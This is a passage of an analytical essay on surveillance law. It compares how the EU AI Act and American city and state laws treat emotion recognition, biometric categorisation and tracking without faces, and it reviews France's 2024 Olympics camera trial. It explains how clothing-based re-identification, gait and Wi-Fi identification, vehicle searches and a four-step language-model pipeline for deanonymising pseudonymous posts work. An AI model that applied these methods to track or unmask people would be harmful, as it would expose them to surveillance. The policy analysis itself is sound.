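The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) adopt a narrower reading. They apply the definition in Article 3(39), which requires biometric data, so that the ban has a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. This makes some sense, because without the limit a program that infers emotions from text would be illegal in an office but would not even count as high-risk emotion recognition in a shop.

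But the next clause of Article 5, on categorisation, uses both a defined term and the words "based on their biometric data", so the drafters could have written the same limit into the emotion clause. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that legislators added two bans to Article 5 in July 2026, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, but did not change the emotion clause. They may have been satisfied with the Commission's reading, or may not have considered it.

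The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The court may not get a case soon, since a year after the Article 5 bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement of any of them. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026), a paper on predicting people's emotions before they express them, already uses the narrower reading. It notes that the Act "does not categorically cover text-only inference" and that most of its experiments use only text, but it still recommends informing the people monitored.

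### How people type and what they write

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system that infers emotion from the way someone types uses biometric data, but one that analyses the written text does not. Their example of text analysis is a program that judges the tone of an article. The same reasoning applies to the very different case of an employer analysing staff messages for emotion, because the content of a message is not a bodily or behavioural measurement. The 2026 draft also treats stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, as non-biometric.

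If an employee types an angry message, the employer breaks the ban by detecting the anger from the timing of the keystrokes, but not by detecting it from the words. Speech raises the same problem. *The Model Hears You* (2025) found that AI models that process audio directly can detect emotions in workplace settings despite some safeguards. If an employer instead transcribed a call and asked a language model how the employee felt, the ban would probably not apply on the Commission's reading, even though the answer might be the same.

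Whether the distinction makes sense depends on what the ban is for. The recital behind it justifies the ban on the grounds that the science is weak and the results can be discriminatory and intrusive. It also cites the fact that workers and students have little power to object, a reason that applies equally to text.

The first probably does too. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) cites a review finding that facial movements are not reliable signs of particular emotions across contexts. It also cites a study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personalities from old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own answers, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation. Personality is not the same as a passing emotion, but the result gives little reason to trust text more than faces.

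The best argument for treating biometric signals differently from text is that reading them is more intrusive. Most people can keep a feeling out of an email, but few can control the rhythm of their typing or a tremor in their voice. Horiuchi accepts that signals this hard to withhold can justify extra duties. He objects to protecting people only when such signals are used, because an employer could then obtain the same score, such as "emotionally unstable", from an applicant's writing without being covered by the rules. He proposes rules that would apply whenever technology produces a claim about an identifiable person's mental state, and would become stricter with the intrusion and the consequences.

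Dropping the biometric limit from the ban would also have a drawback, because it could outlaw a writing assistant that warns an employee that a draft sounds angry. That is a reason to draft a ban on reading emotions from text more carefully, perhaps by limiting it to monitoring by the employer, rather than to leave text out. For now, other rules have to cover the practice, including data protection law and the Act's separate high-risk rules for software that evaluates workers.

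### Whose emotions, and why the employer wants them

Whether this ban applies depends largely on whose emotions the software reads. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use software that listens to calls and tracks its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking customers' anger on the same calls, though the 2026 draft classes that use as high-risk. This distinction fits the concern about unequal power quite well. The guidelines also protect job applicants and people applying to a school or university. A language-learning app may read its users' emotions if they choose it for themselves, but not if a school requires them to use it.

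The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. "Safety" means life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify, and an employer may not scan staff for burnout or depression under the medical exception. But the Commission also allows a call centre to read its employees' emotions for their personal training, if the results are never shared with human resources and cannot affect their careers. That seems reasonable, but an employer who does this is relying on a non-binding document for an exception that is not in the law.

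### Tiredness, pain and smiles

Recital 18 says that emotions do not include physical states "such as pain or fatigue", and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Few people would want to ban those systems, but the exclusion is not limited to preventing accidents.

As a result, an employer that measures stress in people who work with dangerous machines needs the safety exception, and the guidelines then forbid it to use the data to judge their performance. An employer that uses the same cameras to measure tiredness needs no exception, so that restriction does not apply. A warehouse could score how tired its workers look and use the scores to decide whose contracts to renew without breaking this ban. Data protection law might stop it, but these workers have at least as much to lose as workers whose employer measures their boredom, which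 the guidelines treat as illegal.

The rules cover some systems that infer attention and exempt others. According to the European Commission, a school may not use emotion recognition to infer whether its students are attentive. The 2026 draft exempts a car system that detects when a driver "loses focus" from posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze. The distinction may be meant to separate boredom in the classroom from drowsiness on the road, but a camera may record the same drooping eyelids in both.

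Software that infers pain from a face may still fall under the high-risk rules through another operation, categorisation. The draft classes a system that infers patients' health from their gait as high-risk categorisation, and pain software could well be treated the same way.

Observing an expression is not emotion recognition either. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, but inferring from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy is banned. The Commission warns that calling an emotion an "attitude" does not avoid the ban. A shop that pays cashiers a bonus for each smile has a better defence, because it makes no claim about how they feel. A regulator would have to show that the shop was using the count to judge their mood.

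### Sorting people by sensitive traits

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to work out their race, politics, religious or philosophical views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Systems that infer other traits the GDPR specially protects, such as health or ethnic origin, are high-risk rather than banned. Age and gender are on neither list, so an age estimator is outside the high-risk biometric rules even if it processes biometric data.

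Similar systems can fall into different groups. The 2026 draft describes airport cameras that sort passengers by ethnic origin as high-risk, although inferring their race would be illegal. The European Commission says that the ban doesn't cover sorting people by skin colour, which many people would regard as much the same as inferring race. A system that infers someone's religion from a tattoo is illegal, but one that infers it from a headscarf or a cross is not biometric categorisation, because clothes and accessories are not biometric data.

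Personality is another gap. Recital 16 includes "personality traits" among the categories that biometric software can sort people into, but neither list of sensitive traits includes them. An employer breaks the emotion ban if it uses software to rate an applicant's face as "excited", but apparently not if the software rates the face as "conscientious". Rating personality is still subject to the Act's high-risk rules on recruitment, but the scientific objection to it is at least as strong as the objection to rating emotion.

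The ban exempts labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets". Developers need this exemption to find out whether a system works worse for some groups, since they cannot compare error rates by race without knowing the race of the people pictured. Article 4a, added in July 2026, lets providers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards.

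The exception is worded more loosely for police. Its final words, "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", do not repeat the requirement that the dataset be lawfully acquired. Taken literally, they could exempt any police system that sorts people by race. The Commission reads them together with the rest of the exception and gives modest examples, such as filtering suspected child abuse images by age, eye colour or scars to identify victims. That reading is safer, and recital 30 supports it by referring to datasets acquired in line with the law.

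A second exception is part of the definition of categorisation, so it removes a system from the high-risk rules as well as from the ban. It covers a feature that is "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". Examples that can qualify are a tool that shows a shopper wearing a product and a face filter on a social network, the kind of feature that led to lawsuits in Illinois. Sorting users by apparent political views to sell advertising does not qualify, because a platform can show advertisements without it.

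### American laws that call all of it facial recognition

Some American legislatures put several of these operations under one name. Boston's ordinance of June 2020, printed with the Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020), bans city officials from using "face surveillance". Its definition is close to San Francisco's but adds "capturing information about an individual" from the face. The ban therefore probably covers software that guesses a passer-by's mood or age, which San Francisco's definition leaves out. The Council also avoided San Francisco's trouble with phones by exempting devices that use face recognition only to authenticate their users.

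Boston's police were worried about a different kind of mixed system, BriefCam, which they used to search and summarise video. They told the Council that they could switch off its face recognition and keep the rest. They called the draft's exceptions vague, and the committee's list of amendments did not address the point. The ordinance forbids possessing software that "performs" face surveillance, but its exception for software that blurs images requires that the software not even have "the capability" of performing face surveillance. This suggests that the drafters distinguished between having the function and using it, and that BriefCam is allowed with the function off.

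Vermont's police moratorium, Act 166 of 2020, names emotion more directly. Its definition of facial recognition covers analysing a face to determine someone's sentiment, state of mind or propensities, including how dangerous they are. It does not mention associations or movements.

Massachusetts has the widest definition of the three. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 220* extends "facial recognition" to the head and body and to inferring "emotion, associations, activities or the location of an individual". A parallel definition covers gait and voice. But the statute's main requirement, that police make a written request and usually have a court order, applies only to a "facial recognition search", which means comparing an unidentified face with still images of identified people.

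| | Identification | Verification | Emotion | Associations, activities or location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's definition | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Boston's definition | Yes | Yes, with an exception for devices | Probably | Possibly, if inferred from the face |
| Vermont's definition | Yes | Not named | Yes | No |
| Massachusetts' definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Massachusetts' duty on searches | Only against still images | No | No | No |

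A Massachusetts officer who used software to read a suspect's emotions would be using "facial recognition" as the statute defines it, but this section would not require the officer to ask anyone. The statute also exempts phones that recognise their owners and blurring software, although the duty on searches would not have restricted either.

The definition also seems to be missing an "or" before "that uses". It describes a process that helps to identify someone or capture information about them "that uses" their features to infer emotion and the rest. Read literally, it excludes software that only matches faces to names. The definition for gait and voice includes the "or", and a court would probably read one into the definition for faces.

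The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), a bill that a legislative committee recommended in October 2025, would add the missing "or". It would also remove emotion from the definition and add a separate clause forbidding police to infer emotions. Police could then get a warrant to identify a face in a felony case, but not to use software to judge what the person was feeling.

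## Finding and following people without using their faces

San Francisco's and Boston's bans apply only to software that works from a face. Police can often follow someone through a day's video without using their face, because a red jacket and a grey backpack may be enough to pick a person out of a crowd. Several companies now sell software for this kind of search. Researchers have also recognised people by the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals, and have used language models to match anonymous posts to the people who wrote them. These methods are weaker than facial recognition in important ways, but they can serve some of the same purposes, and laws that cover only facial recognition don't apply to them.

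### Veritone Track

Most of the criticism has focused on Track, a product made by Veritone, an American company that sells AI software for analysing video. An operator can search footage by body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories, according to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025). Track can then assemble a timeline that follows one person across places and cameras. The footage may come from police body cameras, drones, YouTube, or residents' doorbell cameras and phones.

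By May 2025 Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. Federal prosecutors had begun using it in criminal investigations in August 2024. The public sector made up only 6% of Veritone's business but was its fastest-growing market.

Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, told MIT Technology Review that the company built Track starting from the question "if we're not allowed to track people's faces, how do we assist" in finding criminals. By then, at least a dozen states limited the use of facial recognition, according to Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025). Steelberg also gave the practical reason that Track works when a face is hidden or out of view. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, had given a different account in StateScoop's *New vehicle and people tracking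 software doesn't need biometrics or license plates* (2024), tracing the product to police who needed to track suspects in riots and retail thefts. Both accounts may be true, but only Steelberg cited legal limits as a reason for building Track.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) learned of Track from MIT Technology Review's reporters. Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, called it "a potentially authoritarian technology" and said it was the first product he had seen that made it feasible to track particular people on a large scale. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, said facial recognition needs footage in which the face is clear. Track does not, so police may now search video that they would previously have ignored. If someone wears the same boots, coat and backpack every day in winter, Wessler said, following that person across many saved videos is "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

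Gacek replied that Track is a "culling tool" that helps investigators find the important parts of a video faster, not a general surveillance tool. Most customers may well use it that way. But the search that saves a detective from watching hours of video also produces a record of where someone went, so the reply doesn't really answer Wessler.

Gacek told StateScoop that customers looking for riot suspects "generally know who they are" and only need to find them in the footage. A definition based on identifying people could miss this use even if it covered clothing, because the police have already identified the person.

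Veritone's descriptions of Track show how unclear the word "identify" is. Its product page advertised Track as capable of "uniquely identifying" people without personally identifiable information. A footnote in Intel's July 2026 brochure, *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows*, states that Track "does not perform automated identification or enforcement". Both statements can be true only if the first means picking a person out and the second means naming them. American courts have had much the same disagreement over face templates.

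The brochure also describes Track as a tool for recorded video. In May 2025 Steelberg had said the company was less than a year from running it on live feeds.

There is less evidence about whether police use Track to get round a ban. The Marshall Project (2025) listed this kind of software among the ways departments can "skirt" the rules, and MIT Technology Review used the same word in its headline. But the magazine acknowledged that it was unclear whether anyone had adopted Track in a place that bans facial recognition, and Steelberg would not name the court cases that had used evidence from Track. The reporting does establish that the company designed a product around these laws. San Francisco police would still need the Board's approval to use it, because the city's wider definition of surveillance technology does not depend on faces.

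### How the software searches

In attribute search, a detector first finds every person in each frame of video. A second program labels each person with features from a fixed list, such as "red upper clothing" or "backpack", and the operator searches the labels.

Text-to-image person search does not need the fixed list. Engineers train one neural network to convert pictures into lists of numbers and another to do the same for sentences, so that a picture and an accurate description of it produce similar lists. The operator types a description, and the software ranks everyone in the footage by how well they fit it. In November 2026 the video company 3dEYE launched a search that accepts either a description or an example picture. Its customers can turn any search into an alert that runs around the clock, so they don't have to wait for the recording.

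Person re-identification software matches the same unnamed person across different cameras. It converts an image of the whole body into a list of numbers, much as facial recognition does with a face. Veritone's Track grew out of this method. Veritone launched the product in October 2022, under the name Tracker, just after buying Vision Semantics, a London company known for re-identification. Track marks "human-like objects" in each frame and returns the closest matches to the person of interest for a user to review.

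Researchers usually measure how often the first result shows the right person, which they call rank-1 accuracy. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports 96.5% on Market-1501, a standard collection of street pictures of about 1,500 people, and 86.8% on a harder collection, MSMT17. In these tests, everyone the software looks for is in the collection. Police often don't know whether a suspect passed a camera, and if the suspect did not, software that only ranks candidates will put a stranger first. Lighting also causes errors. In one of the paper's examples, a conventional system matched a person to the dark silhouette of someone else on a bicycle.

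### When people change their clothes

A change of clothes reduces accuracy much more. *QA-ReID* (2026), a method designed for this problem, ranked the right person first in 64.1% of searches on the PRCC image collection and 42.9% on the LTCC collection when the person wore different clothes in the two pictures. The accuracy of conventional methods dropped sharply under the same conditions.

Those collections are also small. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) reports that PRCC has 221 people in two outfits each, and LTCC has 152 people in two to 14 outfits each. A city's cameras record far more people, which makes the search harder.

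Some published scores on a third collection, VC-Clothes, are higher, but its 512 "people" are characters from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. *QA-ReID* reaches 86.3% on it, and *Thinking Before Matching* reaches 90.2%. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods work on real streets.

The tests may be harder than police work in other ways. *MINER* (2026) starts each search from a single picture, whereas an investigator may have several. People also tend to change only some of what they wear, as in Wessler's example of the winter coat. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* includes a mixed test, in which some pictures of a person show the same clothes and others show different ones. This test is probably the closest to following someone over a week.

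Facial recognition has two advantages that better re-identification software won't remove. A face changes slowly, so a template can still work years later. Governments also hold large collections of named faces, from mugshots and driving licences, but nobody keeps similar records of clothing. Police can therefore use facial recognition to get a stranger's name from a picture, while with clothing alone they can only look for more pictures of that person.

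### How few features single someone out

Clothing can still narrow a search quickly. Suppose police are looking for one person among 50,000 at a public event and know five things about the person's appearance. Suppose also that these features are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change a person's chance of having another. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Share of the crowd | People left | Bits supplied |
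|---|---|---|---|
| Dark trousers | 1 in 2 | 25,000 | 1.0 |
| Glasses | 1 in 4 | 6,250 | 2.0 |
| White shoes | 1 in 10 | 625 | 3.3 |
| Red jacket | 1 in 20 | 31 | 4.3 |
| Grey backpack | 1 in 10 | 3 | 3.3 |

Multiplying the shares gives 1 in 16,000, or about three people in 50,000. An officer could check them by eye in a minute.

The last column gives the same calculation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Narrowing 50,000 people to one takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. A feature shared by one person in *n* supplies log₂ *n* bits, and the five features together supply log₂ 16,000, or about 14.0. The shortfall of 1.6 bits leaves three people instead of one. A sixth feature shared by a third of the crowd would roughly make up the difference.

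Real features are often correlated, which can make a combination of them less useful for narrowing a search. If the red jackets belonged to stewards who all carried the same grey backpack, the backpack would rule nobody out, and about 31 people would remain. Correlation can also help the searcher: if people in red jackets hardly ever carried backpacks, the combination would be rarer than the multiplication suggests.

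Knowing the time and place helps much more. If a camera shows the person using a station entrance during a ten-minute period when only 500 people used it, the search needs 9.0 bits, and the same five features still supply 14.0. The chance that any of the other 499 people also fits is about 3%. Locations alone can be enough. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by de Montjoye and others that four points in time and space singled out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

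The example assumes that the software reads every feature correctly. If it read each of the five features correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right for the person sought only 59% of the time. A filter that excludes everyone who fails one test would miss that person in the other 41% of cases, so ranking people by how well they match the description is usually safer.

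After singling someone out, the police still have to get the person's name from somewhere else, such as a ticket, a bank card or a car.

### Walks and Wi-Fi signals

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. Camera-based systems typically extract the walker's outline from successive frames and convert the sequence into numbers that reflect stride, posture and build. They can work from behind or when the face is covered, and they depend less on the colour of someone's clothes. A heavy bag, a long coat, an injury or a new camera angle can disrupt them.

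Wi-Fi can pick up some of the same information without a camera. A body changes a radio signal that passes through or around it, and a neural network can learn each person's pattern. *WhoFi* (Avola, Emam and colleagues, 2025) reported a rank-1 accuracy of 95.5%, but this may not be comparable to the camera results because the data covered only 14 people, who took short walks through one test area between two routers. The recordings did include some changes of clothing, as the walkers wore a T-shirt, then added a coat, then a backpack.

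*BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) describes a much larger test, with 197 people recorded and usable data for 161. The method uses the reports that phones and laptops send back to a router to help it aim its signal. Devices broadcast these reports unencrypted, so an eavesdropper within range doesn't need the network's password or any special equipment. The system identified people from their normal walk with 99.5% accuracy, whereas guessing would have succeeded less than 1% of the time.

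The conditions were still favourable. Everyone followed the same path, and the researchers asked them not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. Each person took part for no more than an hour, so the test walks came soon after the training walks. The system also chose only among people in its training data, so an eavesdropper would first have to collect labelled recordings of each target.

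Todt and colleagues suggest that a phone could provide the label. If someone carries a phone past a café every day, a system could link their walk to the phone's hardware address. If they later leave the phone at home when they attend a protest, a precaution civil rights groups often advise, the system could still recognise their walk and connect it to the phone. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it over weeks or in a crowd.

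The two groups also describe the technology's privacy very differently. Avola and colleagues call Wi-Fi sensing "privacy-preserving", although their system outputs a "biometric signature" meant to be unique to each person. Todt and colleagues told their participants that the recordings would be biometric data subject to the GDPR's strictest rules.

### Cars

A licence plate is unique, so a plate reader can identify a vehicle from the plate alone. It photographs the plate, converts the characters to text and stores them with the time and place. The vehicle register lists the owner's name, although the owner may not be driving.

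Flock Safety supplies license plate readers to more than 5,000 American communities, according to Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*. Police in Norfolk, Virginia, which has 172 of the company's cameras, have conceded that it is "difficult to drive anywhere of any distance without running into a camera".

In October 2024 Veritone updated Track to search for vehicles by make and model. Gacek told StateScoop that police wanted this because criminals often remove or change their license plates. Make and model alone are weak evidence, since a city may have thousands of nearly identical copies of a popular car. They are more useful when the time and place are known, as in the crowd example.

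Flock has since built OS Investigate, a tool that can search for vehicles or people without a plate, name or physical description. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an investigation by WIRED, whose reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. In fourteen of its ready-made searches, an officer instead supplies a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, such as visiting three or more shops in three days, and the tool returns the vehicles or people that fit. It can then add names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers. Flock says the tool is still in testing. The files show what it is meant to do, but not how often its leads are right or what checks run on Flock's servers.

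Cars can also help overcome the main weakness of clothing searches. If an officer follows a red jacket from camera to camera until its wearer gets into a car, the plate can lead to a name without the use of a face at any step.

Footage from plate cameras may not stay separate from facial recognition, either. Flock says it won't add facial recognition to its devices. But Bot Mutiny's *VIDIZMO Pitches Facial Recognition on Flock Camera Data* (2026), drawing on reporting by 404 Media, says that in May 2026 another company, VIDIZMO, offered police in Johnson City, Tennessee, a platform for searching Flock's data "by face, vehicle, or object". VIDIZMO's chief executive said the company had not yet run facial recognition on Flock footage or built the tool needed to export that footage.

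### Anonymous posts

People who write online under a pseudonym also reveal details about themselves, such as their job, home town, hobbies and where they studied. A skilled investigator could always combine these to identify them, but it took hours, so few people were worth the effort. Lermen and colleagues show that this now takes little effort with language models.

Researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the names, links and other direct identifiers. A language model summarised each user's posts into a profile, and another with web access tried to identify the person. It named 226 of the 338 (67%) correctly, got 25 wrong and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

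The group also tried the system on interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publication to hide the scientists' identities. Of 33 scientists who had described their past research, the system appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves and could not fully verify them.

For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a system with four steps:

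- A language model extracts identifying details from a person's posts.
- The system converts them into numbers and finds the most similar profiles.
- A second model reasons about which of those profiles, if any, is the same person.
- The system scores its confidence, so that its operator can set how sure it must be before it names anyone.

They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45.1% of the matches, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

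The number of candidates matters less than one might expect. At a looser setting, where 90% of answers were correct, the system found 68.3% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. How much people reveal matters more, because each detail rules out more candidates, just as each detail of a person's clothes narrows the search in a crowd. In a separate test on film discussions on Reddit, the system matched 3.1% of users whose two sets of posts had only one film in common, but 48.1% of those with ten or more in common.

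Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate how many people the method would find, because people who link their accounts to their real names are probably less careful than those who want to stay hidden. The method also needs a fair amount of the person's writing. Police could not use it to identify a silent stranger in a video, so it is an alternative to facial recognition only for identifying people online.

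### Which laws cover these methods

The table shows how BIPA, San Francisco's face recognition ban and the AI Act's rules on biometric systems apply to each method. The BIPA entries assume that a private company runs the software. Few courts or regulators have considered these methods, so most entries rest on the wording of the laws.

| Method | BIPA | San Francisco's ban | AI Act's biometric rules |
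|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute and text search | Not covered: physical descriptions are excluded | Not covered: no face | Disputed: clothes are not biometric data, but build or hair colour may be |
| Person re-identification | Not covered: whole-body appearance is not listed | Not covered, unless the software also uses the face | Disputed: it mixes clothes with build, and may not establish who anyone is |
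| Gait recognition | Not covered: gait is not listed | Not covered: no face | Covered if it establishes who someone is; disputed if it only follows them |
| Vehicle tracking | Not covered: a car is not a body | Not covered: no face | Not covered: a car is not a body |
| Identification from Wi-Fi | Not covered: not listed | Not covered: no face | Probably covered on the same terms as gait |
| Matching anonymous posts | Not covered: writing samples are excluded | Not covered: no face | Not covered: what people write is not biometric data |

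The entry on re-identification under San Francisco's ban depends on whether the system uses faces, which a city department could find hard to check. A network trained on pictures of whole bodies may learn to use the face when it is visible, even if nobody designed it to. Veritone stated in 2022 that its method does not use facial features. A department could test this by blurring every face before the search and seeing whether the results changed.

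The dispute under the AI Act has limited consequences for attribute search, because hair colour and build are not among the sensitive traits that the Act restricts, even if sorting people by them counts as biometric categorisation. Skin colour is closer to those restricted traits, though the European Commission also leaves it outside the ban. A Veritone spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that Track uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users could not search by it.

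If Illinois replaced its list of body parts with the AI Act's wording, BIPA would probably cover gait and Wi-Fi. It still would not cover jackets, cars or forum posts, because any definition of biometric data, however wide, is limited to measurements of a person. A legislature that wants to cover them has to regulate the searching or the following itself, an issue that also arises in British proposals on object recognition.

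The Act's definition of identification has another gap, even for methods that clearly use biometric data. It requires comparison with a database for the purpose of "establishing the identity" of a person. Software that recognises the same unnamed pedestrian on 20 cameras arguably doesn't establish who that person is. But if the last camera shows the pedestrian unlocking a front door, the police can use the address to find out who lives there without AI.

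## France's trial of camera analysis without facial recognition

For the 2024 Paris Olympics, France allowed police and transport operators to run AI on public camera footage, but only to detect eight kinds of event. It barred facial recognition and the use of biometric data. San Francisco and Boston, by contrast, had banned one use of AI and left most others alone. The French trial tested whether a law can allow AI to monitor what people do without allowing it to identify them.

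### What the law allowed

Article 10 of the *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* let software analyse images from public cameras and drones in real time until 31 March 2025. The software could be used only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It could cover the venues, their surroundings, and the transport and roads serving them. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each deployment, for up to a month at a time.

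Under paragraph IV, the software may not use a biometric identification system, process biometric data, apply any facial recognition technique, or automatically link its results with other personal data. It may only alert an operator to a listed event, and nobody may prosecute a person or make a decision about them based on the alert alone.

A decree of 28 August 2023 listed the eight events:

- abandoned objects
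- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of travel
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire

This closed list excludes more than the bans on biometrics do. The national railway, SNCF, and the Paris transport operator, RATP, had planned to test software in 2024 that searched for the owner of an abandoned bag by clothing colour and general shape. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), reports that they cancelled the test partly because the new law made no provision for such searches. The list kept these searches out of the trial without anyone having to decide whether clothing or body shape is biometric data.

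### How the software detects an event

The supplier trains the software on short video clips, each labelled to show whether it contains the event to be detected. Technicians then calibrate each camera by marking a zone in its picture and choosing which events to detect there and the thresholds for an alert. To detect crowding, the software estimates how many people are in the zone and raises an alert when the density passes the threshold. One setting required more than ten people and a density of over five per square metre.

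To detect abandoned objects, the software looks for items like suitcases that have had nobody beside them for a set time, such as a minute. It raises a false alarm if the owner is standing just outside the picture. It can also miss a bag whose owner has left, because it cannot tell people apart and treats any stranger who comes close as the owner. To correct that error, the software would have to recognise the owner again, which is the kind of function the law was meant to exclude.

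The alert gives only the camera, the date, the time and the type of event. The image doesn't mark the person or object that triggered it. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without being influenced by the software.

### Where it ran and how well it worked

Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes ran the software at 33 events. At its widest, the trial covered about 70 places and 800 cameras. Cannes used a product from Videtics, while the other three used one from its competitor Wintics, so the evaluation mostly describes the Wintics product.

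| Event | User and period | Alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 79% |
| Forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 | 74% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 88% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 90% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 100% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 22% |
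| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 | 33% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 57% |

These figures show how often an alert was right, but not how many events the software missed. Someone has to watch the same footage or stage events for the cameras to find that out, and the users rarely did either. The settings also affect the results. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no crowd movement alerts during the Olympics.

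During the Olympics, the software sent SNCF 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which only 21 were worth checking. Of the rest, 168 were false, mostly because of station furniture, puddles and reflections, and 81 were technically correct but flagged cleaning equipment. The software also sometimes mistook people sitting still for objects, particularly homeless people, and a ban on biometric data does not prevent that kind of error.

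Fall detection worked so poorly that the Paris police dropped it after calibration, and in Cannes the software mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. Only Cannes tested weapon detection. During the film festival, the software reacted to outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, but missed some of the guns police officers were carrying. It had improved by the Christmas market, where it detected soldiers' weapons. It also detected a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall, and this was the only alert in Cannes that officers went to check.

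The festival alone had produced 37,194 alerts. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone.

Correct alerts seldom led to action elsewhere either. RATP's software gave 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, and staff passed 14 of them to the security control room. The Paris police attributed one intervention to the software, after an intrusion at the Vaires-sur-Marne site. SNCF counted four during the Olympics and Paralympics.

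The Comité d'évaluation attributed this partly to the exceptional number of police and security staff, who would have noticed most problems anyway. Dumortier (2026) recalls in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that both the committee and members of parliament concluded that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games. Because staffing was so high, the trial gives little evidence of how useful the software would be in a thinly staffed station on an ordinary night.

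### Is a moving body biometric data?

Article 10 contradicts itself if analysing people's bodies and movements counts as processing biometric data, because its first paragraph authorises the analysis and its fourth forbids processing such data. The government maintained that there was no conflict, and the Conseil d'État, which advises it on bills, agreed that the software would neither collect nor use biometric data.

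The Conseil constitutionnel (2023), France's constitutional court, upheld the article on 17 May 2023, with the reservation that prefects must end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply. It counted the absence of facial recognition and biometric identification among the safeguards. Its definition of biometric data, like the GDPR's, covers only data that "allow or confirm" someone's unique identification.

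The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2023) had urged parliament to ban the software, arguing that analysing bodies and behaviour does involve biometric data. Five associations, including the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme, also opposed the article in a submission to the constitutional court (OLN, 2023).

Article 10 does not define biometric data, but it places the software under the GDPR, so the GDPR's definition is the natural one to use. Critics can easily show that the software performs technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, because SNCF's system drew outlines around people and detecting a fall depends on the position of a body. Unique identification is much harder to show. Software can count the people on a platform without identifying any of them, and if it confuses a bag's owner with a passing stranger, it is clearly not recognising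 individuals.

The critics' best argument rests on the word "allow", because gait recognition works from outlines much like the ones SNCF's system drew, though the system deleted them immediately. As with age estimators, if data counted as biometric whenever some other program could identify a person from them, ordinary video would be biometric too. On the legal text, the government has the better case for these eight events, but its case would be weaker for software that follows the same person from camera to camera.

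The definition matters less once a human takes over. After an alert, an operator can follow the person by eye on other cameras. At the Gare du Nord in Paris, the software flagged someone on the Eurostar tracks without identifying them, the operator alerted station security, and police arrested the person further on. The Comité d'évaluation acknowledged that people dispute whether it is lawful to spot a silhouette and then follow it in this way, but accepted for the time being that it is.

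The committee also suggested that the software is not high-risk under the AI Act because it improves the result of a human activity already completed. This argument is unconvincing because the software examines the footage first and the operator then checks its alert.

In a 2022 opinion, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, considered that software for detecting suspicious behaviour changes both the degree and the nature of surveillance in public streets, and that only a specific law could authorise it. This reasoning avoids the dispute over biometrics and addresses the critics' concern more directly, because people may behave differently under automated observation even if the system never identifies them.

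The public may not consider the distinction very important either. In a survey of 1,005 people for the evaluation, 81% supported AI cameras that detect risky situations without recognising anyone, and 76% supported cameras that recognise a particular person or their physical characteristics.

### Whether the closed list held

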